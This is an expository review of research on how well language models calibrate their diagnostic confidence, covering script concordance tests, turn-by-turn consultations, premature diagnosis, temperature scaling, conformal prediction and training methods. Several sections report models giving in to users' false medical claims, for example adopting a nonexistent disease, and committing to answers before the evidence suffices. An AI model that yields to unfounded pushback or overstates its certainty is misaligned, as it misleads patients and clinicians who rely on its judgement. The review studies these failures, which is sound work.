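A third option is to count a plan as right if experts would choose it. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, 57.5% of 160 chatbot answers matched the majority choice of an expert panel. Of the 68 that didn't, 19 raised no safety concern, and counting those as acceptable would raise accuracy to 69%. The experts agreed only moderately, so a different panel might have supported some of the answers counted as wrong.

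Script concordance tests make use of such disagreement. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the format. For example, a doctor is considering a CT scan for an elderly patient with a suspected clot in the lung, then learns that the patient has had kidney trouble, which the contrast dye could worsen. The examinee rates how this changes the case for the scan, from −2 (strongly contraindicated) to +2 (strongly indicated).

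The credit for a rating is the number of experts on the panel who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular rating. If 15 experts choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, these ratings earn 1 point, 2/15 of a point and 1/15 of a point.

If 18 experts split seven, six and five, the most popular rating earns a full point although only 39% of them chose it, so this credit isn't a probability. A model that picked that rating could reasonably report 39% confidence if "right" means agreeing with a randomly chosen expert, or 100% if it means earning full credit.

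In a 2025 study, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 script concordance questions. According to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the results, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. Models matched or beat medical students on several tests but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. These scores are lower than the models' usual exam results, but partial credit makes the percentages hard to compare.

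In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o on script concordance questions, reversing their usual order on medical tests. Each of these questions has five fixed answers, so exam rankings can fail to carry over even when models are given options to choose from.

The models also chose extreme ratings too often, which the researchers call overconfidence. Education News Canada's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that some recent changes meant to improve reasoning made this worse. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. That is poor but less striking than it sounds. Four of the five ratings imply that a detail matters, so a model choosing at random would make the same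 mistake 80% of the time.

Overconfidence here means reacting too strongly to new information, which is different from being more confident than one's accuracy justifies. For example, a model could rate a finding +2 and still report only 50% confidence in that rating.

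## Consultations in which the facts arrive turn by turn

At the start of a consultation, the man with the blisters tells the model only that a rash has suddenly appeared on his chest and arms. Many conditions could cause this, but suppose shingles is the most likely and is the cause in 30% of patients who start with this description. A model that answers "shingles" at this point should report 30% confidence, and should revise that figure as he tells it about the fever and the blankets.

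Confidence in the diagnosis also isn't enough to determine whether the model should keep asking questions. The model might be 60% confident in its diagnosis for each of two patients, in one case because it hasn't asked about fever yet and in the other because it has asked everything and two diagnoses still fit. It should question the first patient further and refer the second to a clinician. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) adds this choice to the gate, which at each stage can accept the diagnosis, continue gathering information or defer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, likewise separate two faults behind a premature diagnosis, overconfidence in the diagnosis and a poor decision to answer at all.

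Calibration has to hold at each turn. For example, a model might always report 60% confidence but be right 30% of the time after the first message and 90% of the time after the last. If a researcher pools those two turns, the model's expected calibration error is zero. But it is 30 points overconfident at the first turn, when wrongly deciding to stop asking questions does the most damage.

### Twenty-seven confidence measures as the facts accumulate

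Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested how a model's confidence changes as it learns more about a patient. They used 171 cases from DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset whose symptom lists GPT-4.1 rewrote as dialogues; 231 from MediTOD, which they describe as real doctor–patient conversations; and 181 from MedQA, which they kept as written reports but without the answer options. The models first saw a single turn or sentence of each case (the "1%" level), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of it, and gave a free-text diagnosis each time. Accuracy rose roughly linearly as the models saw more of each case.

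The researchers computed 27 confidence measures for Llama-3.1. For GPT-4.1, they computed only the 11 that can be computed without access to the model's internals. This table gives the AUROC of the measure they picked to represent each family and of their own method, MedConf.

| Model | Cases | Token probability | Sample consistency | Stated confidence | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | DDXPlus | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.722 |
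| | MediTOD | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| | MedQA | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1 | DDXPlus | – | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.795 |
| | MediTOD | – | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.672 |
| | MedQA | – | 0.667 | 0.642 | 0.690 |

Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each token it writes, had an AUROC of 0.766 on MedQA but 0.501 on DDXPlus, which is no better than chance. The lack of answer options can't explain the difference, because the model answered in free text on all three datasets. A hospital that chose token entropy because it worked on exam cases could not have used it to tell right answers from wrong ones in these dialogues. Stated confidence was never the best measure on the exam cases, but its AUROC stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 on all three datasets.

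The sets also cover different diseases and were written in different ways, so the dialogue format may not be the cause. But token probabilities did poorly on both sets of dialogues, only one of which was synthetic.

Ren and colleagues trace part of the problem to long medical names. Llama-3.1 wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it writes as five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but the remaining tokens were then nearly certain, so the average token probability was 0.754. For example, a first token at 0.10 followed by four at 0.92 would give about that average, although the probability of the whole name would be only 0.07.

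Sample consistency has a different weakness early in a consultation. A patient who has mentioned only a fever could have flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model may still answer "flu" on every run because flu appears far more often than the other two in its training data.

#### What a correlation of 0.989 means

The study's other main result is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.989 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on DDXPlus. The researchers first averaged confidence and accuracy over all the cases at each level of information, so this figure rests on only six points and is not strong evidence of near-perfect calibration.

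If accuracy rose from 10% to 60% over the six levels while confidence rose from 90% to 95%, both in even steps, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the model would be overconfident by 80 points at the first level and 35 at the last. A correlation of 0.989 therefore shows that average confidence and accuracy rise together as the model receives more information, but not that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time at any stage. An ECE or Brier score could help test that, but the main results include neither.

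Averaging also hides whether the model is more confident about the patients it diagnoses correctly. On DDXPlus, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a higher correlation than MedConf (0.989 against 0.936) but a much lower AUROC (0.682 against 0.795). With only six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

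### Counting the findings that are missing

MedConf tries to build the sufficiency of the information into the confidence figure. Suppose a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model's first diagnosis is appendicitis. MedConf then works in four steps:

1. It retrieves 15 passages about appendicitis from medical literature, textbooks and Wikipedia.
2. The model turns them into a list of expected findings and labels each one by its importance.
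3. The model marks each finding as supported by what the patient has said, contradicted by it, or missing.
4. The model weighs these marks and gives a score from 0 to 100.

In this example the fever counts as support, but several decisive findings are missing, and the score is 30. The model chooses that number itself, and the procedure does not ensure that answers scored 30 are right 30% of the time.

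MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six comparisons, by margins of 0.02 to 0.11, though the study gives two figures for Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus, 0.722 and 0.772. The gain depends on the whole procedure, since leaving out the retrieval, the list of findings, its structured format or the importance labels lowered the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.69, about what the model achieved by simply stating its confidence.

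MedConf's score was also more stable than the model's stated confidence. When the researchers repeated one or two turns of a dialogue in different words, adding no new information, the model's stated confidence in a typical case varied by 48% of its average, and MedConf's score by 12%.

#### Using confidence to decide when to stop asking

In the simulated consultations that followed, the model questioned a virtual patient until its confidence, as scored by Llama-3.1-style measures, reached a preset threshold. It then gave its diagnosis.

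| Confidence measure | Average utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement between runs | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

MedConf reached the same accuracy as stated confidence in fewer turns. Part of that difference may come from the thresholds, since a lower threshold for stated confidence would also have shortened its consultations. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to well-calibrated scores, but only 36% of the diagnoses were right. If the threshold was well above 36% and most consultations ended by reaching it, MedConf was badly overconfident when it stopped.

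#### Asking the model whether it knows enough

A simpler approach is to ask the model directly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, using guessing games in which clues gradually identify an object or a city. Their P(Sufficient) measure works like P(True), except that the model judges whether the clues rule out every answer except the proposed one. The table gives the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy at each stage of a game, in percentage points.

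| Measure | Llama-3.1-70B, objects | Llama-3.1-70B, cities | Qwen2.5-72B, objects | Qwen2.5-72B, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60 | 66 | 48 | 67 |
| Agreement between runs | 33 | 57 | 46 | 69 |
| P(True) | 68 | 80 | 42 | 58 |
| P(Sufficient) | 13 | 5 | 46 | 28 |

Asking about sufficiency helped Llama greatly in both games but Qwen in only one. The gaps are large partly because the games are hard until the last clues. Llama guessed the right city on only 19% of turns, which favors any measure that gives low figures.

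A second test is better evidence that the question itself matters. The researchers replaced a real clue with an empty exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" "Yes." In the city game, Llama-70B's P(Sufficient) fell from 14% to 3% after an empty turn but rose to 28% after a real clue. Qwen-72B's P(True) rose by 15 points after an empty turn, as if a longer conversation were evidence. A patient who chats without adding anything relevant might also raise P(True).

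The models also received a summary of the clues in one prompt. Accuracy changed little, but in the object game Llama-70B's P(Sufficient) fell from 35% to 15%. So calibration measured on a written case summary may not hold in a conversation, even when the facts are the same and accuracy is similar.

### Answering before the facts are in

Fang and colleagues measured when models commit to an answer. Their MINT benchmark from April 2026 divides 1,035 exam and dermatology cases into pieces and shows 11 models one piece at a time. In one arm, the models saw the question and its options first and were told to wait until they had enough information to answer, though they could change their answer later. In the other arm, they saw the question only after the last piece. The table shows accuracy on the MedQA cases.

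| Model | Whole case at once | First answer | Final answer | Question asked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

Although the models were told to wait, they gave over 55% of their first answers within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a medically trained model, nearly always answered after seeing the question and options but no facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

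MINT kept the answer options in view, so it separates the effect of splitting the facts across turns from the effect of missing options. Receiving the facts in pieces hardly affected GPT-5-mini's final accuracy. Answering early lowered its accuracy by 19 points, but it recovered nearly all of them by changing 20.0% of its answers from wrong to right and only 1.7% from right to wrong. Med42-70B recovered less, and its final accuracy was 11 points lower than when the question came last. Answering early seems to have made later facts less useful to it.

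A hospital that acted on the first answer would get the 76.5% accuracy rather than the 94.8%. But MINT didn't record confidence, and a first answer is a poor substitute for it. The models could revise an early guess without penalty, so GPT-5-mini may have answered when it was only, say, 60% confident, which would make it underconfident at 76.5% accuracy.

Laboratory results seemed to prompt early answers. When they came at turn 2 of 10, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75% of cases, compared with 14% when they came at turn 5 and 8% at turn 10. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases. The figures for turns 5 and 10 would be lower anyway, because the model had often answered before the results arrived.

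#### When an answer is final

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did not let the model revise its answer. They divided 1,050 published case reports into about 26 observations each and listed ten possible diagnoses. After each observation, the model had to either wait or give a final answer. Three other models marked where the evidence first ruled out all but one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. People checked only some of these marks.

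Without extended reasoning, models still answered early: Qwen3-8B in 99% of cases, Qwen3.8-27B in 37% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 25%. Extended reasoning raised the share to at least 94% in all seven models tested with and without it, and Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 73% to 37%.

This study did measure calibration, using the probability of the model's leading candidate. Extended reasoning raised expected calibration error (ECE) in all seven models. For Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 0.31 to 0.74. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the ECE values themselves. With 73% of answers right, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.27 to ECE, so either the model was far underconfident in some answers or the ECE and accuracy figures cover different predictions.

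Fu and colleagues found that, on exam questions, reasoning before answering raises the probability a model gives to its chosen option, especially when that option is wrong. That may have happened here too, but the models also had fewer facts when they answered. A model can therefore reason well about a complete case and still be badly overconfident in a consultation, because it answers too soon.

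Changing the order of the early evidence altered the final outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, even though the models' probabilities were usually similar by the time the evidence was sufficient. So confidence is only a loose guide to when a model will answer. When Feng and colleagues stopped the models from answering before the evidence was sufficient, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 points. A hospital couldn't copy this directly, because nobody marks when the evidence about a new patient becomes sufficient.

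Some models instead fail to answer at all. Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in only 11% of cases but never answered in 60%, so it got 34% of all cases right. It was right in about 85% of the cases it did answer. The researchers then added a system that looked up which findings distinguish similar diseases, using a reference work compiled from published case reports. The system also required a supporting quotation from the patient's record before accepting an answer. Unanswered cases fell to 8%, and overall accuracy rose to 85%.

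#### The same problem without answer options

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) looked for early commitment in free-text replies to health questions. Where physicians had judged that more context was needed and there were no signs of danger, GPT-5.4 gave inappropriate guidance in 73% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 96%. Where there were signs of danger, the five models gave inappropriate guidance in only 5% to 36% of cases.

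Language models graded the replies, and some of the failures were mild. When a patient described recurrent hand tremors, for example, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up, which is less dangerous than settling on a single diagnosis.

Among these five models, the ranking also changed with the format, so a model's restraint on the exam was a poor guide to its restraint in free text. Claude Opus 4.7 chose an answer most often (81%) when researchers had removed the right option from exam questions, but it had the lowest failure rate (59%) on free-text questions designed to provoke unsafe advice.

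Prompting a model to hold back can replace premature diagnoses with missing ones. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, models made most diagnoses before experts judged the evidence sufficient. When prompts let them abstain, the models diagnosed later, but in many cases they never reached a diagnosis. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) proposes calibrating estimates of the expected clinical harm of stopping now, which gives more weight to overlooking a serious disease.

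### When the user disagrees

In a later turn, a patient may insist that the model is wrong without adding any facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested the effect of such pushback on three small open models, using free-text trivia and science questions that were not specifically medical. After each answer, the user sent a message meant to persuade the model to change its answer, and the researchers computed ECE separately for each turn.

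With confidence measured by average token probability, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.26 on TriviaQA and from 0.07 to 0.22 on science questions. The model changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than it corrected wrong ones, and its confidence in the new answers stayed high. In 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, its answer had gone from right to wrong. Averaged over several confidence measures, ECE rose by about 10 points for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B but only 3 for Gemma2-9B.

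Pooling the turns would have hidden much of this. Llama's pooled ECE on TriviaQA was 0.09, close to its first-turn figure. The researchers also trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state, using accuracy at each turn as the target. With this network, second-turn ECE stayed below 0.10 for all three models.

The right response to a patient's disagreement depends on what the patient knows. "It can't be shingles, I've had these blisters every summer" contains a fact that should lower the model's confidence, while "It can't be shingles, I'm sure of it" gives almost no evidence. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) notes that earlier simulations often mixed new facts with insistence, so it was unclear which the model had reacted to. In its own test, nine models talk to a simulated patient who holds a mistaken belief. In one example, the patient suggests "Vorliera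 syndrome", a disease that doesn't exist, and within one turn Gemma-3-27B switches to it from the correct diagnosis.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that models accepted false medical claims 2.8 times as often when a user made the claim to challenge their answer as when it was part of the first question. In these challenges, the odds that a model gave in were 2.6 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson. A model may therefore agree with a clinician who questions its diagnosis to check it, even if the clinician is wrong.

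### Consultations with real people

The largest study with lay users is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). They asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models, and others used different sources. Bean and colleagues concluded that people were better off with an online search or their own judgement.

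The trial's main outcomes were the conditions people identified and the actions they chose, which don't show whether the models' confidence was justified. No study with patients or lay users seems to have compared a model's confidence at each turn with whether its diagnosis was right.

The conversations suggest why calibration might be worse with real people. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of them and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong information. The researchers also concluded that tests with simulated users fail to predict such problems.

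Simulated patients usually answer accurately when the model asks the right question, but a real patient may forget a relevant detail, or say there was no fever because nobody took a temperature. Confidence calibrated on simulated patients would therefore be too high for real ones unless the model allowed for such mistakes. MedConf's list of missing findings could help with omissions, but a false statement that fits the diagnosis would count as support and raise the confidence score.

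## Whether a correction fitted on exam questions works on free text

If a model is overconfident on exam questions, a hospital could lower the model's confidence figures until they match its exam accuracy, then apply the same correction to free-text answers about patients. This would save physicians the work of grading free-text answers, because a program can grade exam answers. No study seems to have fitted a correction on medical exam questions and then tested it on free text, but the paired test by Testoni and Calixto allows a rough calculation. On the exam, GPT-5.1's average confidence was 3.5 points above its accuracy. Subtracting 3.5 points from every confidence figure closes that gap but leaves 17.4 of the 20.9 points of overconfidence in free text.

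| Model | Gap on the exam, in points | Gap in free text | Left after subtracting the exam gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 33.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9.8 | 37.4 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5 | 20.9 | 17.4 |

The earlier doubts about the entropy scale and the judge apply here too. If both problems were as bad as they could be, which is unlikely, GPT-5.1's free-text gap would be only about 3 points, and the exam correction would remove all of it. Qwen would still be about 8 points overconfident.

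### Dividing the scores by a temperature

Researchers usually correct confidence with a method called temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each answer letter before turning the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number $T$ first:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The researcher chooses the $T$ that maximizes the overall probability of the correct answers to a set of graded questions. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident. For example, $T=2$ turns probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 into 0.54, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.12. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model gives the same answer with lower confidence.

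Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested temperature scaling on two small open models from 2024, using 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from another exam set. Mariya fitted each temperature on half the questions in a set and tested it on the other half.

| Model and exam | Accuracy | Fitted $T$ | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
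|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 56% | 8.7 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 43% | 10.9 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Jais-7B, English | 37% | 3.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Jais-7B, Arabic | 31% | 5.7 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

Scaling with a single number removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error, but it didn't make the confidence figures equally useful. After scaling, nearly all of Jais's Arabic answers had confidence close to 30%, which is about how often it was right. Keeping only the fifth of answers it was most confident in lowered its error rate from 69% to 54%. For Qwen in English, the same rule lowered the error rate from 44% to 10%.

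Both models needed a higher temperature on the Arabic exam than on the English one. The exams also differ in subject and difficulty, so the cause is unclear, but the right temperature evidently depends on the questions as well as the model.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections on one set of maths problems and tested them on another. Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, a harder version of it, while corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. This is probably because a correction fitted on easy questions lowers confidence on hard ones, though not enough, while one fitted on hard questions lowers it too much on easy ones. Free text is harder than the exam, so a correction fitted on exam questions would probably improve calibration on free text a little.

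The GPT-5.1 figures fit this explanation. Its confidence was measured by how often repeated answers agreed, so there are no raw scores to divide by a temperature, but dividing the log odds has the same effect. If every answer had the average confidence, a temperature of 1.2 would close the gap on exam questions. On free text, that temperature would lower average confidence from 90% to 86% and leave 17 points of overconfidence, the same amount that subtraction left. Closing the free-text gap would take a temperature of about 2.7.

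A correction fitted on exam questions can also make confidence in free text less accurate. GPT-5 was about 2 points underconfident on the 500 MedMCQA questions, so a correction fitted there would raise its confidence. If GPT-5 is overconfident in free text, as GPT-5.1 was, the correction would make it more so. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained to make decisions, where some fitted temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence, and didn't always suit the final test. The paper therefore replaced any temperature below 1 with 1. A hospital could apply the same rule so that a correction fitted on exam questions never raises a model's confidence.

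Free text also raises the question of which scores to divide by the temperature. An exam temperature applies to the scores of four letters, while a written diagnosis has a score for every possible token at every step. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) applies a temperature to those token scores, but fits a new one for each model and dataset. The paper argues that this is an efficient and sound way to adapt a model to a new domain.

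### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a confidence figure. The set is designed to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a researcher has 99 graded exam questions and records the probability the model gave to the right option on each one. The cutoff is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. If it is 0.07, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.07. If the model gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains A and B.

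The method assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Its right answer is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of reaching the cutoff. The model doesn't need to be accurate or calibrated. But the method fails if the new questions are harder, because their right answers will tend to have lower probabilities and will miss the cutoff more than 10% of the time.

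In Mariya's tests, the sets contained the right answer at almost exactly the chosen rate in all 24 combinations of model, exam and settings. But the sets had to be large for weak models. At the 90% level, the average set contained 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 89% for Jais in Arabic. A clinician could learn nothing from two thirds of Jais's Arabic sets, because they listed every option.

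The 90% is also an average over all questions. With the temperature-scaled probabilities, Qwen's sets contained the right answer for only 81% of English microbiology questions and 78% of Arabic surgery questions. Single-option sets, which a hospital would be most tempted to accept without review, were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic.

On a four-option exam, a set of answers can always reach the target by including every option. Free text has no options, so the hospital would have to build the list from the model's own suggestions, which may not include the right diagnosis. Only 68.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranked lists contained it. A cutoff can only remove answers from a list, so no cutoff could have turned those lists into sets that contained the right diagnosis 90% of the time. Mariya notes that researchers have extended conformal prediction to open-ended text, but the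 guarantee from a cutoff fitted on exam answer letters still wouldn't apply to written diagnoses.

### What graded free-text cases could fix

A hospital could instead fit the correction on free-text answers that physicians have graded. Byun and colleagues did something similar for questions about medical images, although a language model graded the open answers. They used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated confidence into a corrected one. For the three mid-sized models, this correction lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on yes/no questions and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones.

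Each curve was fitted to one type of question, and no curve fitted to yes/no questions was applied to open ones. Averaged across all eight models, the gap measured by agreement between repeated answers was 16 points on yes/no questions and 31 on open ones. This suggests that subtracting the yes/no gap from the open-question gap would leave about 15 points.

The number of graded cases a hospital needs depends on what it wants to know. With 100 graded answers, an accuracy of 69% is uncertain by about 9 points either way. That is enough to show that a 3.5-point correction is too small for GPT-5.1, but not enough to tell whether the right correction is 15 points or 25. Checking a gate takes more work, because to be 95% sure that fewer than one in twenty accepted answers is wrong, the hospital would have to grade 59 accepted answers and find no errors.

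The graded cases must also resemble the cases the hospital will use the model on. Agreement between answers can overstate accuracy on diagnosis and understate it on treatment, so a single correction fitted on both could suit neither. A correction fitted on full case summaries may not suit the first few turns of a consultation. Grading errors would also carry over into the corrected figures.

#### When the ranking is lost

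If a model's confidence scores no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones, correcting the scores can't restore that ranking. In tests by Byun and colleagues, Platt scaling left AUROC, which measures the ranking, unchanged. In the worst case, a hospital could only assign the same 69% confidence to every free-text answer from GPT-5.1. That would remove the overconfidence, but clinicians would still have to check every answer.

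Improving the ranking takes new information about each answer. MedConf's list of missing findings is one source. Byun and colleagues used another, comparing the model's answers about an image with its answers about a slightly altered copy to estimate whether they depended on what the image showed. They combined this score $h$ with the original confidence $c$:

$$\text{corrected confidence}=\sigma(a\,c+b\,h+d)$$

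Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are fitted on graded answers. On open questions, AUROC rose by an average of 0.07 across the eight models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 0.64 to 0.75 when confidence was based on agreement. Between 10 and 25 graded examples gave most of the benefit, and going beyond 100 to 200 added little.

On yes/no questions, the gains from this score were inconsistent. The difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" worked better there, but a free-text answer has no such pair of scores. A hospital that chose its extra information by testing on fixed options could therefore choose something that is unhelpful or unavailable for free text.

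### Training a model to report better confidence

Some researchers train models to judge their own answers better instead of correcting their confidence scores afterwards. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct test of whether such training carries over from multiple choice to free text. The test used general MMLU questions, with and without answer options, and small models that are now old.

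A small network that took the model's internal state as input did well on multiple-choice questions but carried over poorly to open-ended ones. Fine-tuning, which also adjusts the model itself, carried over well. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat methods that needed no training. This is the best evidence that confidence learned on exams can be useful in free text, although the open questions were still exam questions and not clinical cases.

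*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called CalibSFT. Reasoning models mostly state a few high confidence figures. Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence struggles to change this, because it can't reward low figures that a model almost never gives. CalibSFT first teaches the model to use the whole scale. It collects 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one.

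The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on eight sets of maths questions and eight sets from other fields, none of them clinical. The table shows the averages.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other fields | AUROC, other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

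Outside maths, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error, but the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Adding reinforcement learning (RLCR in these figures) improved both. Most of the questions in both groups ask for a short answer in the model's own words, so the comparison tests the effect of changing the subject, not of removing the answer options.

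*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also kept the format fixed, training models on one set of free-text trivia questions and testing them on another. One of the methods it was compared with was designed for multiple choice and had to be adapted before it could be used on free text.

#### Using the pre-trained model as a guide

Training a model to follow instructions usually makes it more overconfident. To correct this, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the temperature that brings the finished model's probabilities closest to those of a pre-trained model that hasn't had this training. They don't need the right answers to do this. They use only questions on which the two models choose the same option, because when the models disagree, the pre-trained model's confidence is about a different answer, and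 matching it would make the finished model underconfident.

On MedMCQA, this method lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.21 to 0.07, using a much smaller pre-trained model, Gemma-3-12B, as the guide. For Qwen2.5-72B, it did as well as a temperature fitted on graded answers. The method would be especially attractive for free text, where physicians have to grade the answers.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on open questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. They asked each model whether the proposed answer was correct and adjusted the probabilities of "yes" and "no". ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.05 for Qwen2.5-32B. A yes/no question doesn't need a list of answer options, so a hospital could do the same with a diagnosis. But the temperature wasn't fitted on exam questions, and the method depends on the pre-trained model being well calibrated on the new task, which nobody seems to have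 checked for clinical free text.

#### Training on medical images

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. The training included copies of the questions with the image blacked out or the wrong options replaced, to teach the models to lower their confidence when they lost useful evidence. The table shows MedGemma-4B's results on two sets it had not trained on.

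| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

On MedXpertQA, the harder set, the confidence figures became much more realistic but still couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training can therefore correct the overall level of confidence on another set of multiple-choice questions without showing which answers are more likely to be right. The researchers say their work doesn't address open-ended clinical questions, where an answer can be partly right.

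### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no graded answers or training. Models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, so the researchers suggest putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right.

The test used MMLU questions with and without the answer options. The table shows how much lower the expected calibration error (ECE) was, averaged over six open models, when the answer was presented as the user's.

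| How the model reported its confidence | Improvement in ECE, options | Improvement in ECE, no options |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| A percentage | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| A phrase such as "very high" | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The improvement was smaller without the answer options but still substantial. The same effect appeared on maths problems and TruthfulQA, and in GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice MMLU, where ECE was 0.08 to 0.11 lower. The remedy may carry over to free text better than a temperature fitted on exam questions, because it changes only the wording of the request and has no fitted number that could be wrong there.

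The new wording could help less with answers a model actually gives. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have chosen. Three quarters of these were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence was likely to improve ECE. The researchers also don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the new wording helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The wording can't help with confidence measured by agreement between repeated answers, which is how Testoni and Calixto measured GPT-5.1's 21-point gap.

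Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test the remedy on clinical cases. *Why LLMs Give In* found that models give in more often to users who claim to be physicians, so if a hospital's system presented a model's diagnosis as the doctor's opinion, the model might become more confident in it, not less.
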